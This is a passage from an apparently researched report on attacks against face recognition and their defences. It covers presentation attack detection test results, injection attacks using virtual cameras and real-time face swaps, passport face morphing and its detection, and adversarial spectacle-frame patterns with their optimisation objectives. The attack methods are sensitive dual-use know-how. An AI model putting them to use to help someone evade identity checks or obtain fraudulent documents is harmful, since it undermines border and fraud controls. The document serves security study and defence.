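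NIST withheld the descriptions of the attack types that few or no developers detected well. All of them were already documented in public, so developers could have built defences, but NIST did not want them to tune their software to its test, and real attackers do not announce their methods either. A police force reading the results therefore cannot tell whether its own suspects could buy or make type 4, the hardest for the software to detect.

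### Why evasion is harder to detect

The gap between the two columns of NIST's results partly reflects who took part. STCON, which had the best result on silicone masks, did not enter the evasion task. The impersonation task had 82 entries and the evasion task had 27, so comparing the best results would favour impersonation even if the tasks were equally hard.

The gap between detecting impersonation and detecting evasion remains when the same algorithm processes the same pictures. An entry from the Taiwanese company Cyberlink missed 1% of the silicone masks when set to detect impersonation and 60% when set to detect evasion. For type 4 the figures were 13% and 63%. Ngan and colleagues took such differences as evidence that the two functions might target different kinds of attack, but offered no further explanation.

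Software probably detects evasion less well than impersonation because evasion takes many more forms. An impersonator has to present something that looks like a particular face, while an evader only has to stop looking like themselves, and can do so with things honest people also wear, such as the surgical mask that NIST counted as an evasion attack. If software has to flag all such changes while rejecting no more than 1% of honest people, its threshold may have to be so high that it misses obvious fakes. Commercial demand probably matters too, since banks and phone makers worry mostly about impersonation. Evasion detection doesn't have to be worse, though, as software from the British company Onfido missed 5% of silicone masks in both tasks.

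Small changes in the threshold can greatly affect how many fakes an algorithm misses. In the evasion task, Cyberlink's algorithm missed 60% of silicone masks when its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine people, but only 1% of masks when it was set to reject 4.1%. A casino with a guard at the door might accept that trade-off. For type 4, even the best algorithm had to reject 19% of genuine people to bring its misses down to 1%.

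On a street camera, presentation attack detection could in principle flag a disguise that prevents a match. Officers would still not know who was wearing it, though, and if they stopped everyone whose face looked altered, they would stop many people wearing scarves, make-up or medical masks.

### What later tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since used volunteers and phones to test PAD for services that verify people's identity remotely from a selfie and a photo of an identity document. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, DHS chose six active and 15 passive systems to represent the state of the art for its first test, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), recruited 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.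 The median system missed 2% of the screen and paper attacks, and the worst missed 88%.

The median active system accepted genuine users 85% of the time, and the worst did so 41% of the time. The active systems' false rejection rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. The median passive system rejected no genuine users, but the worst accepted them only 62% of the time.

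DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which set pass thresholds and more demanding goals. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive systems accepted enough honest users to pass, but only one stopped enough attacks. That system, from the US company Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%, and took 2.3 seconds. Among the active systems, only Idemia Public Security's passed on every measure, with an APCER of 3.3%, a BPCER of 4.8% and an average transaction time of 23 seconds. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected 6% of honest users, one percentage point over the limit.

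The passive results are consistent with a market in which customers complain about rejected users but seldom see the attacks that succeed. They also undercut the assumption that active methods are always safer, as Paravision's chief product officer pointed out, though one good passive system out of twelve is weak evidence for trusting passive PAD in general. Comparing these results with NIST's 2023 figures can't show a trend, because the attacks, cameras and pass marks differ.

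An attacker with a 1.7% chance of success per attempt could still get through by trying many times. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* notes that someone attacking a phone-based check can work in private, at little cost, and make repeated attempts. Forty independent attempts would give about even odds of at least one success, so even a system this good needs a limit on attempts.

Lighting and equipment can cause errors even when nobody attacks the system. In September 2024, researchers working for DHS photographed 634 volunteers with three models of smartphone. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, eight of which were in active use as of 2024. The vendors had set their systems to a target BPCER of 1%, and the researchers tested whether each system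 stayed below 3% on the phone with which it performed worst.

Seven of the nine did so in office lighting with a staff member guiding the volunteer. Four did when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in dim light. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14, 38% using a Google Pixel 7 and 4% using a Samsung Galaxy S22. In a statistical model of all the results, automatic capture doubled the odds of a wrongful rejection, and dim light roughly quadrupled them, raising a typical rate from 1.4% to 5.4%.

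Howard and colleagues did not test the systems with fakes, so their figures do not show how many attacks the systems would have missed in the dark. The figures do suggest an indirect risk to security. If people complain about using their phones at night, an operator may loosen the threshold for everybody, and the system will then let through more attacks in good light as well.

These tests all used close-up pictures of people who faced the camera. Faces caught by a street camera are smaller, less detailed and often at an angle, so PAD error rates in surveillance are probably higher than the published ones.

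### Getting behind the camera

An injection attack puts false images or video into the data path after the camera. On a phone or laptop, the picture passes from the sensor through the operating system to an app or browser, and then to a server. An attacker who controls the device can install a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a camera but supplies whatever video the attacker chooses. Ngan and colleagues, whose test did not cover injection attacks, noted in 2023 that software on a personal device may not readily distinguish a virtual camera from a physical one.

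Presentation attack detection (PAD) for physical fakes looks for signs such as paper texture, the edge of a tablet or silicone, so it can miss an injected video, which has none of these. The video may even be a genuine recording of the victim, with real skin, blinking and movement. Infrared and depth sensors help only if the attacker cannot fake their readings too.

Real-time face swapping lets an attacker respond to random challenges that would defeat a simple recording. The software tracks the attacker's head and expression and replaces their face with another in each frame. When the system asks the user to turn left, the attacker turns left and the false face turns too. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools and related injection methods. Many were imperfect, but some already produced convincing impersonations in real time.

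On 23 July 2026, Google introduced a selfie video that people can record to help recover their accounts. The user follows prompts to move their head, and Google may later compare the saved video with a new one. Google said the feature had active liveness detection and protections against deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection*. Khambholia's *Red-teaming Google’s new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough* describes how a team at Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, tried to enrol a false face on one of the company's own accounts.

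A team member made the requested movements while commercially available software swapped their face and passed the altered video to the browser as camera input. Google's system accepted the false face in both of two attempts on a Windows laptop. Two attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and Khambholia doesn't claim otherwise. Khambholia adds that the team did not take over anyone's account or show that a different person could later use the false face to recover an account.

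The test was also easier for the attacker than impersonating someone would be. At enrolment, the saved video becomes the reference for later comparisons, so the false face had to look live but did not have to match a particular victim. The weakness is still serious for any organisation that collects faces remotely, because once a false face is in the database, even accurate matches can point to the wrong person or to someone who does not exist.

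According to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, ESET adviser Jake Moore used AI-generated images and free software to open a bank account for a person who did not exist. Moore, who once worked in a British police digital forensics unit, then closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked the method.

### The railway station test

In his other demonstration, WeLiveSecurity reports, Moore added himself to a watchlist at a busy London railway station and walked through the monitored area while face-swapping software replaced his face with Tom Cruise's in the camera feed. The recognition system, which the site says UK police also use, never flagged him.

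Moore's face swap depended on access to the video feed, so a wanted man could not do the same just by carrying a device past the cameras. eGospodarka's *Czy można ukraść rysy twarzy?* ("Can facial features be stolen?", 2026), a Polish account that quotes another ESET analyst, explains that Moore had the operators' permission and connected the recognition software directly to the station's cameras. Without the face swap, the software picked him out of the crowd and alerted security staff by radio. With it, a virtual camera intercepted the video and changed his face before the picture reached the software. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* also describes a controlled test that he had discussed with security staff, and names the station as Waterloo.

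A passer-by could not have done this, because nothing that someone carries past a camera changes the signal in its cable. The recogniser received a picture of Tom Cruise's face and correctly found that it did not match Moore's. The test showed that the system had no working check on whether its video was authentic. This weakness matters if an intruder gets into the camera network, or if an insider or a hostile intelligence service can tamper with it. The test does not show how often disguised people go unrecognised by a camera that nobody has tampered with.

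The accounts differ on what a human would have noticed. WeLiveSecurity writes that anyone searching for Moore on CCTV would have seen the actor instead, while Biometric Update reports that the CCTV looked normal to human operators. Perhaps the swap was smooth enough to go unnoticed, or the staff were watching a different feed. If the staff had the unaltered feed, they could have exposed the attack by comparing it with the recogniser's feed.

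### Protecting the path from lens to matcher

In camera attestation, a camera signs each image with a secret cryptographic key held in protected hardware, and the receiving server checks the signature. The signature can prove where the image came from, and an image that someone has altered or substituted on the way will fail the check. Attestation would have stopped the station test if the cameras had signed their video and the recogniser had refused anything unsigned.

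Attestation proves that a picture came from a certain camera, but not that a live person stood in front of it. An attacker can play a face swap on a good screen and film the screen with the trusted camera. The signature will be valid, but this is now a presentation attack, so presentation attack detection (PAD) has a screen to detect. A system that uses only attestation or only PAD leaves the attacker an obvious way round it.

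Police forces can use attestation more easily than banks because they can choose their own cameras and control the network. A bank has to accept pictures from millions of devices it doesn't own. It can instead ask for evidence of device integrity, such as whether someone has modified the phone's operating system or whether the video comes from a virtual camera. But in an attack, that evidence comes from a device the attacker controls. A dedicated phone app can usually gather stronger evidence than a web page on a laptop, the setup Reality Defender used in its test.

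Signal analysis checks the video itself for signs of tampering, such as changes in the characteristic noise that camera sensors leave. Editing a video or compressing it a second time can disturb this noise. Face swaps may also flicker at the edge of the face or show the face lit from the wrong side. Moore told his audience that rapid movement, extreme lighting, side views and checks of the same person by several cameras still cause trouble for deepfakes. At a station, an attacker would have to alter every feed consistently. But these detectors also raise false alarms, and heavy compression can remove the traces they need.

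Moore overstated the problem when he argued that blinking and head turns no longer offer meaningful protection. In the DHS tests, some active systems stopped every attack that the testers tried, and a request to turn the head still defeats an attacker who holds up a photograph. His point does hold for an attacker who can inject a good real-time face swap, as Khambholia's test illustrates. Khambholia recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including the source of the video, the state of the device and the account's recent behaviour, with further checks when the risk is high. Reality Defender sells one of these components, but the recommendation doesn't depend on buying it.

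Test standards for injection attacks are newer than those for presentation attacks, such as masks and photographs. ISO/IEC 30107 gives laboratories shared definitions and error rates for presentation attacks. An injection test must also cover the device, the app and the connection to the server. The laboratory may need to keep attacking until it finds a way in, which it cannot do with a fixed set of images. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification for injection tests, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and work on an international standard followed. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September 2026 that DHS was widening its own tests to explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents.

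## False identities at borders

A border gate can admit someone who has no right to the passport they present, even when its camera is filming a real, live face and nobody has tampered with the video feed. This happens when the passport photograph is a morph, an image blended from the faces of two or more people so that each of them matches it. The matcher works correctly but compares the traveller's face with a false reference photograph.

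In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) describe the usual fraud. Someone with a clean record blends their own photograph with one of a person whom border officers would stop, then uses the blended image to apply for a passport. The passport office compares the image with older pictures of the applicant, finds them similar enough and issues the passport. The applicant then gives it to the other person, who also looks enough like the photograph to travel on it. Because the passport is genuine, checking its watermarks and special inks does not reveal the fraud.

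Nobody knows how common face morphing is. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, note that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work, and that measuring the rest would require detection software. The European research project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries. About half had never found a morph and the others had found between one and five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. But Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization, datasets* reported more than 40 cases in Slovenia in 2021 alone, and Science Norway put the European total at over 1,000. The surveyed agencies found about 50 cases at most, so these counts of detected morphs must cover different agencies or periods.

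### How one photograph matches two people

*The Magic Passport* (2014), by Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni, first described the morphing attack in the academic literature. A face recogniser has to accept some difference between two pictures of the same person, because faces age and lighting and cameras vary. It therefore matches any two face templates that differ by less than a set threshold. A morph is a picture whose template is within that threshold of two different people's templates.

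Two people with the templates *a* = (2, 1, 2) and *b* = (1, 2, −2), each of length 3, have a cosine similarity of (2 + 2 − 4)/9 = 0, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 correctly treats them as different people. The point midway between the templates lies in the direction of *a* + *b* = (3, 3, 0), which has length √18, or about 4.24. Its similarity to *a* is (6 + 3 + 0)/(3 × 4.24) = 0.71, and its similarity to *b* is the same, so a photograph with that template would match both people.

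More generally, if two templates of equal length have similarity *s*, the midpoint's similarity to each of them is

√((1 + *s*)/2)

The midpoint therefore matches both people at a threshold *t* whenever *s* is at least 2*t*² − 1.

| Threshold | Lowest similarity between two people at which the midpoint matches both |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |

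The figure on the right is always lower than the threshold, so however strict the system is, some pairs of people won't match each other but will both match the point between them. Raising the threshold only forces the fraudster to find a partner who looks more like them.

Real morphs differ from this calculation because software blends the pictures, not the templates, and the recogniser may place the result nearer to one person than the other. The traveller's live face also differs from the photograph used in the morph. If two ordinary pictures of one person score 0.8, and the differences between them are unrelated to the other person's face, the 0.71 above drops to about 0.57 and the morph fails at a threshold of 0.6. A morph of two people with a similarity of 0.3 would still pass, at about 0.65. This is why Ngan and Grother expect more trouble from pairs of the same sex and of similar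 age and race, and the most from siblings and twins.

At a 2026 workshop of the European Association for Biometrics, Mei Ngan showed results for leading developers including Cognitec, Idemia and ROC. Their miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly in seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. NIST hopes that morphing may "naturally go away" if developers learn to tell twins apart. The geometry partly supports that hope, because a system that separates twins can accept only a very small region around each face.

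### From blended photographs to generated faces

Early morphing software marked matching landmarks on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and moved each pair to a position between them. It then stretched the skin between the landmarks to fit and mixed the colours. Where hair, nostrils or irises did not line up, the result could show a faint second outline. An editor can retouch most of these flaws, and printing and rescanning the picture hides more of them.

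Generative methods produce a new face instead of laying one photograph over another. A neural network represents each face as a set of numbers, combines the two sets and generates a picture from the result. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told the same workshop that generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator, had drawbacks similar to those of landmark methods. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, avoided those drawbacks and produced the hardest morphs to detect in Raja's tests.

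To be dangerous, a morph must look realistic and also match both contributors, the people whose faces it combines, at whatever border they reach. NIST counts a morph as successful against a recogniser if it matches both contributors when the threshold is set so that one in 10,000 pairs of strangers would match by accident. This measures one recogniser at a time. The standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 describes a broader measure, Morphing Attack Potential, which counts how many live pictures match the morph and on how many recognition systems. This example, with invented figures, uses three recognisers and three live pictures of each contributor.

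| Both people match in at least | One system | Two systems | All three systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Two attempts | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| All three attempts | 65% | 40% | 15% |

Depending on how it counts success, a laboratory could accurately report that 90% of these morphs work or that 15% do. The 15% are the most useful to a criminal, who cannot choose which software a foreign airport runs. Biometric Update reported Franco's early results with the measure from the workshop. Franco sees recognisers becoming more resistant while the attacks also improve, which is slightly more hopeful than Ngan's account of the same systems.

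### Detecting a morph from one picture or two

A passport office handling a first application may have only the photograph the applicant sent in. Single-image morph detection checks that photograph for traces of morphing, such as odd skin texture or unnatural edges around the iris. Its weakness is that different software leaves different traces.

Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. One algorithm, from the University of Bologna, missed only 5% on one set of pictures, but the university had also developed the morphing method used to make that set. Most of the algorithms flagged nearly every photograph that had been printed and rescanned, including the genuine ones.

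Five years later, the best results were far higher. NIST reported in August 2025 that, with false detections held at 1%, the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs from software they had trained on. But detection could still fall to well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. A passport office cannot know which program a fraudster will use, so it is safer to plan with the lower figure.

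Differential detection also uses a second picture known to be genuine, such as one that a border gate has just taken. The detector checks whether the two faces differ in the way that two photographs of one person normally do, so it no longer depends on flaws in the image. Blending in a stranger's face moves the template towards the stranger's, unlike the changes caused by age and lighting. In the example above, subtracting the traveller's template from the sum used to make the morph gives (3, 3, 0) − (2, 1, 2) = (1, 2, −2), which is the accomplice's template.

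Researchers call the equivalent process for real images demorphing. At the 2026 workshop, Raul Ismayilov of the University of Twente presented a system that tries to reconstruct the accomplice's face, and NIST has added a demorphing track to its tests. If demorphing works well, an investigator gets a picture of a second suspect as well as a warning that the photo was morphed.

Differential detectors are more consistent across kinds of morph. In 2025, NIST reported accuracy of 72% to 90% in the best cases. In 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading algorithm that caught roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one unmorphed photograph in a hundred. The two figures don't show a trend, because NIST keeps adding harder test material, recently including morphs made with two diffusion methods. NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation, last updated in January 2026, now compares detectors at a stricter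 limit of three false detections per thousand.

### What to do with an alarm

Morphs are probably rare, so most of a detector's alarms would be false, as with masks at a border gate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passport office receives 20,000 renewal photographs a day. At a false detection rate of 1%, the detector would flag about 200 honest applicants a day. If staff could investigate only 60 cases a day, the office would have to lower that rate to 0.3%, and the detector would then miss more morphs.

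Ngan and Grother recommend working backwards in this way from the number of cases reviewers can handle. For automatic gates, they suggest estimating how many extra travellers a morph detector would turn away, and perhaps loosening the face matcher slightly to compensate, though this would admit more ordinary impostors. A gate could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves. This would reduce false alarms but make corrupt officials in those countries more valuable to smugglers.

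Ngan has also suggested running detectors in the background at first, so that staff can investigate flagged cases afterwards without delaying anyone. This would give agencies their first real estimate of how many morphs are in circulation, though only of the kinds the detectors can find.

An investigator who receives an alarm at the border can compare the scars, moles and ear shape in the two pictures and read the metadata of a digital photograph. If the passport chip holds fingerprints, they are better evidence, because officials usually collect them in person. A mole or scar that appears in only one picture is weaker evidence, since make-up can cover a mole and a scar may be newer than the photograph.

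The investigator can also take a new, high-quality picture of the traveller and use ordinary face recognition to compare it with the passport photograph and the hurried picture from the gate. For an honest traveller, the passport photograph should match the new picture better than the gate picture, and the two pictures from the same day should match each other best. If the passport photograph scores far below the normal range against the new picture, and the passport is only a few years old, the photograph may be a morph. Ageing, injury and plastic surgery can also cause a low score.

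For renewals, the passport office can search its own database with the new photograph. An honest applicant's earlier pictures should rank first with very high scores, while a morph should return one or both contributors with high but noticeably lower scores. Many passport offices already own the search software, so this is cheaper than buying a dedicated detector. The search will not help with a first application if neither person is in the database.

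### What human examiners notice

In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked 28 people recruited from a university psychology department to act as passport officers. Each saw 49 pairs of pictures, one of a "traveller" and one in a passport frame, and decided whether each pair showed the same person. Nobody had warned them about morphs, which blend two faces. They accepted equal blends of the traveller and a stranger 68% of the time, compared with 8% for a plain photograph of the stranger.

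The researchers then gave another 42 people a short explanation of morphs, an example, and the option of answering "morph". This group accepted only 21% of the equal blends. Some people spotted 14% of those morphs, and others spotted all of them. In a third experiment, users could unlock a Samsung Galaxy S3 phone 27% of the time when its stored image was a morph of their face and a stranger's.

Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, tested whether adding practice helped people spot morphs better than tips alone. Eighty members of the public looked at groups of ten faces, five of them morphs, and at first picked out 48% of the morphs. After reading tips, they found about 70%. Those who also practised on 20 pairs, with feedback after each answer, found 79%.

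The pictures behind these results were easy, which may have made training look like a better remedy than it is. Nobody had retouched them, and the tips told people to look for the ghostly outline of a second face. Kramer and colleagues removed such flaws and repeated the training with another 80 people. When these people had to say which of two pictures was the morph, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for people doing the same exercise in the 2018 study. The earlier training had apparently taught people to spot bad editing.

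Kramer and colleagues also tested morphs face to face. Student volunteers approached 1,410 strangers on a university campus, showed each one a single passport-sized picture and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" People accepted true photographs 83% of the time, morphs 49% and pictures of somebody else 16%. Of the 470 who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned anything like computer editing when asked for a reason to reject it. After reading the tips, people correctly identified 64% of the morphs, but they also mistook 36% of the true photographs for morphs.

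Most of those morphs resembled one contributor more than the other. Only one of the 19 pairs the researchers could compare had equal acceptance rates for both people. A smuggler therefore can't assume that a passport with a morph of two similar faces will work for both people. This makes the fraud harder than the averages imply, although a smuggler can make several morphs and choose the best.

Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues recruited professionals from more than 40 countries for *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022), because students have less reason than border officers to be careful. They used carefully retouched morphs, printed and rescanned some of them, and took the trusted comparison pictures at an automatic border gate. Accuracy here is the average of the percentage of morphs flagged and the percentage of genuine photographs passed, so guessing gives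 50%.

With a trusted picture for comparison, 469 professionals averaged 64%, and 410 of them averaged 59% when they had only the suspect photograph. Specialists in comparing faces did best, at 73% with a comparison picture, while 103 students without experience scored 57%. Individual professionals ranged from 20% to more than 99%. Longer training in face comparison made no significant difference to results with a comparison picture.

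Border guards scored 64.7% with a comparison picture and 55.2% without one. Godage and colleagues give the same two figures for a miscellaneous group of professionals, which may be a copying error. For that reason, and because only 30 guards took the first test, the guards' result is less certain than the average for all participants. The four detection algorithms in the study did better than the human average.

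At the 2026 workshop, David Robertson argued for giving front-line roles to people with a natural talent for matching unfamiliar faces. The 73% for face comparison specialists gives this some support. But in his 2017 experiment, some people who matched ordinary faces perfectly were very poor at spotting morphs, so an agency would need to test for both skills. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026) also recommends accepting the algorithm's answer when its confidence is high and sending uncertain cases to a person.

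### Taking the photograph in person

If an official takes the passport photograph, the applicant cannot submit a morph. Ngan calls this the most effective defence, and it works equally well against old and new morphing software. In 2018 activists got a photomontage into a German passport. Germany is now among the countries where applicants can have the photograph taken in a municipal office.

The main drawback is that every applicant has to appear in person. People in remote areas or living abroad may have to travel far, and the government has to pay for cameras and staff. Ngan and Grother suggest authorising photographers in town halls and post offices to send pictures straight to the passport agency. The agency then has to train and vet the photographers and secure the connection. An unattended photo booth is cheaper, but it needs presentation attack detection to stop an applicant from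 showing its camera a morph on a tablet.

The benefit is also gradual. If a country that issues ten-year passports changes its rules today, some photographs that applicants supplied will remain in use for another decade. A border force also has to accept passports from countries that have not changed their rules, so it will need morph detection for longer than its country's passport office will.

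Live enrolment does not prove that the applicant is entitled to the name on the form. CIN's *Identity Theft in Bosnia and Herzegovina* describes how a member of the Kavač cartel stole the identity of a man living in Subotica, Serbia, who had never applied for a Bosnian passport. Turkish police found documents in the man's name when they arrested the cartel member for organising a murder in Istanbul. After the arrest, the man still went through another six difficult border checks before he felt any relief. A morph detector cannot detect a passport that pairs one person's real face with another person's name, because the photo is not a morph.

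### Why a stored face threatens an officer's cover

Intelligence officers who travel under false names present the same combination, so they do not need a morph. The threat to them is the picture that the gate takes and keeps.

Suppose an intelligence officer enters a country as a sales manager named Miller and returns three years later as an engineer named Ward. If the country has kept Miller's facial image and compares Ward's with its stored images, it finds one person with two names. Its counter-intelligence service can then look up where Miller stayed and whom Miller met, and may suspect those people too. A morphed photo in Ward's passport would not prevent this, because the camera still records the officer's real face. A mask might prevent it at an unattended gate with weak attack detection, but the operation would end if the officer were caught wearing one.

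At a false match rate of one in a million, searching 50 million stored faces would return about 50 wrong candidates for every traveller, so the results need further checks. Sex and age rule out many of these candidates, and fingerprints can settle most of the rest. A foreign service can also repeat the search years later with better software, when the officer can no longer do anything about the stored picture.

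Most of this section is inferred from how the systems work, because intelligence services don't publish their failures. Jeff Stein did report in *Wired* in 2012 that biometric border checks were disrupting the CIA's use of false identities. A former officer told him that an alias could now be used only once per country, because the traveller's biometrics remained tied to the name used on the first visit. The article relied on unnamed sources and concerned iris scans and biometric passports more than face searches.

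The US Justice Department's Inspector General documented a related danger in a June 2025 audit of the FBI's response to "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the mass collection and analysis of data that connects people with places and events. In 2018, according to the audit, someone connected to the drug cartel of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán told the FBI that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City, picked out an FBI official and obtained the official's phone records and location data. The FBI said the hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people they met. The cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and witnesses.

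The audit shows that camera networks can expose an official's contacts to people willing to kill them. It is weaker evidence about biometrics and cover identities, because the official worked at an embassy and the published account doesn't mention face recognition or a false name.

The European Union's Entry/Exit System makes the Miller and Ward problem more concrete. It replaces passport stamps with an electronic record for most non-EU nationals on short stays. The record includes a face image and, for travellers who do not need a visa, fingerprints. Participating countries began introducing the system on 12 October 2025 and had until 10 April 2026 to use it at all their external border crossings. It normally keeps a traveller's file for three years after the last exit. The 2017 regulation behind it allows border authorities to search the system using fingerprints, with or without a face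 image, to check whether a traveller has registered before under another identity.

Lawmakers wrote that provision with overstayers and identity fraud in mind, but a search would link an intelligence officer's two names just as well. The system should also make shared passports harder to use. Once one person has registered with a morphed passport, the system holds their fingerprints and normally a live picture, so a second person using the same passport should fail the comparison. This protection doesn't cover morphed EU passports, because the system does not register their holders.

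### The same weakness at home and abroad

A government that sends intelligence officers across foreign borders under false identities also has to stop foreign officers at its own. Companies that make face recognition software sell to many governments, so a flaw that lets an officer through a foreign gate may also exist in the gates at home. If the intelligence service keeps the flaw secret, smugglers and rival services can find it and use it against the home country. If the service tells the manufacturer, the next update may fix the flaw in foreign gates too, and its own officers could no longer use it.

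An intelligence service may need a weakness in border face recognition for only a handful of journeys a year, while a large country's borders handle millions of travellers, any of whom could exploit it. The border force can reduce its own risk without revealing the flaw by checking fingerprints or sending more travellers to an officer, but an unexplained change at the gates could alert a careful observer.

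Stronger identity checks create the same conflict even without a secret flaw. A country that stores travellers' faces and fingerprints can more easily notice foreign officers who change their names. But other countries can buy the same equipment and use it to check that country's own officers when they travel.

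## Adversarial examples against face recognition

An adversarial example causes a face recogniser itself to make a mistake, whereas masks, face swaps and morphs present a convincing face that the recogniser compares correctly. The attacker searches for a pattern that greatly changes the face template but leaves the face recognisable to a person. The pattern can be faint noise in a digital image or something as visible as coloured spectacle frames or stripes of face paint.

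### How small changes add up

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255, and one entry in the template is a weighted sum of those levels, with every weight either +0.0003 or −0.0003. An attacker who knows the weights can lower the entry by darkening each pixel with a positive weight by one level and brightening each pixel with a negative weight by one level. Nobody would notice changes this small, but each one lowers the entry by 0.0003, and together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3.

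If the attacker instead picks the direction of each pixel's change at random, about half the changes raise the entry and half lower it. They mostly cancel, leaving a net change of typically about √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, a hundred times less than with chosen changes. For an image of *n* pixels, chosen changes have about √*n* times the effect of random changes of the same size.

For example, a photograph might have the template (2, 1, 2), with changes to the image affecting only the first entry. Random changes might give (2.03, 1, 2), which has a cosine similarity to the original of more than 0.9999. Deliberately chosen changes might give (−1, 1, 2), which has a similarity of (−2 + 1 + 4)/(3 × √6) = 0.41. A system with a threshold of 0.6 would then no longer match the person to their own photograph. A recogniser can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail on a deliberately chosen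 pattern.

Real networks pass the image through many layers and are not simple sums. According to *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), researchers first thought adversarial examples were rare blind spots that training had missed. Researchers later attributed them more to the arithmetic above, because each unit in a network responds to a weighted sum of its inputs.

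The same calculation explains why wearable patterns are usually bold. An attacker who can alter only 650 of the 10,000 pixels must change each one by about 15 levels to move the entry by 3.

### The two objectives

Let *F* be the network that turns an image into a template, and let *A*(*x*, *p*) be the image *x* of the attacker's face with the pattern *p* on it. For evasion, the attacker chooses *p* to minimise the similarity to their own template:

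minimise cos(*F*(*A*(*x*, *p*)), *F*(*x*))

For impersonation, the attacker has a photograph *y* of the target and maximises the similarity to the target's template:

maximise cos(*F*(*A*(*x*, *p*)), *F*(*y*))

Impersonation is usually harder because the attacker has to bring the template close to one particular target's, and sometimes no pattern of the permitted size will do that.

With white-box access, the attacker can use gradient descent. The gradient *g* lists how much a small increase in each pixel's value would raise the quantity the attacker wants to reduce. Starting from a plain colour, the attacker replaces the pattern *p* with *p* − α*g*, where α is a small step size, then recalculates *g* and repeats. Sharif and colleagues allowed up to 300 rounds, which took about four and a half hours on a laptop. The method can get stuck on a mediocre pattern, so attackers often rerun it from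 different starting points.

An attacker who sees only similarity scores can make random alterations and keep whichever lowers the score most. This takes far more attempts, and people passing a watchlist camera cannot see their scores.

### Making a pattern work on a real face

When Sharif and colleagues let their software alter any pixel of the face in a digital image, every attempt at evasion and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would drown out such a small change.

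They therefore confined the pattern to a pair of spectacle frames covering about 6.5% of the image, where the colours could change much more. They also added two penalties to the objective. One, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras blur sharp jumps in colour. The other, a non-printability score, rises as the pattern's colours move away from those a printer can produce. For *m* photographs of the attacker, the whole objective was

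minimise [loss(*x*₁, *p*) + … + loss(*x*ₘ, *p*)] + κ₁ × TV(*p*) + κ₂ × NPS(*p*)

The loss measures how far the attacker is from the goal, and κ₁ and κ₂ weight the penalties. The penalties rule out some patterns that would work best on a computer in favor of ones that survive printing.

The attacker adds up the loss over many photographs because a pattern designed for one picture may fail when the head turns. The general method, expectation over transformation, simulates changes in angle, distance and lighting and minimises the average score across them. In this invented example, the attacker wants to stay below a threshold of 0.5.

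| | Facing the camera | Head turned | Dim light | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Pattern B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An attacker who considered only the frontal view would choose A and be recognised when they turned their head. Averaging favours B, which stays below the threshold in all three conditions. A pattern can still have a good average while failing in one condition, and the method offers no protection against conditions that nobody simulated. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial Camouflage* that flat stickers designed this way work poorly on the curves and movement of a human face.

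### The printed spectacle frames

Three of the four researchers behind the 2016 study wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. The researchers had white-box access to both networks they attacked, one of which could recognise only 10 people and the other only 143.

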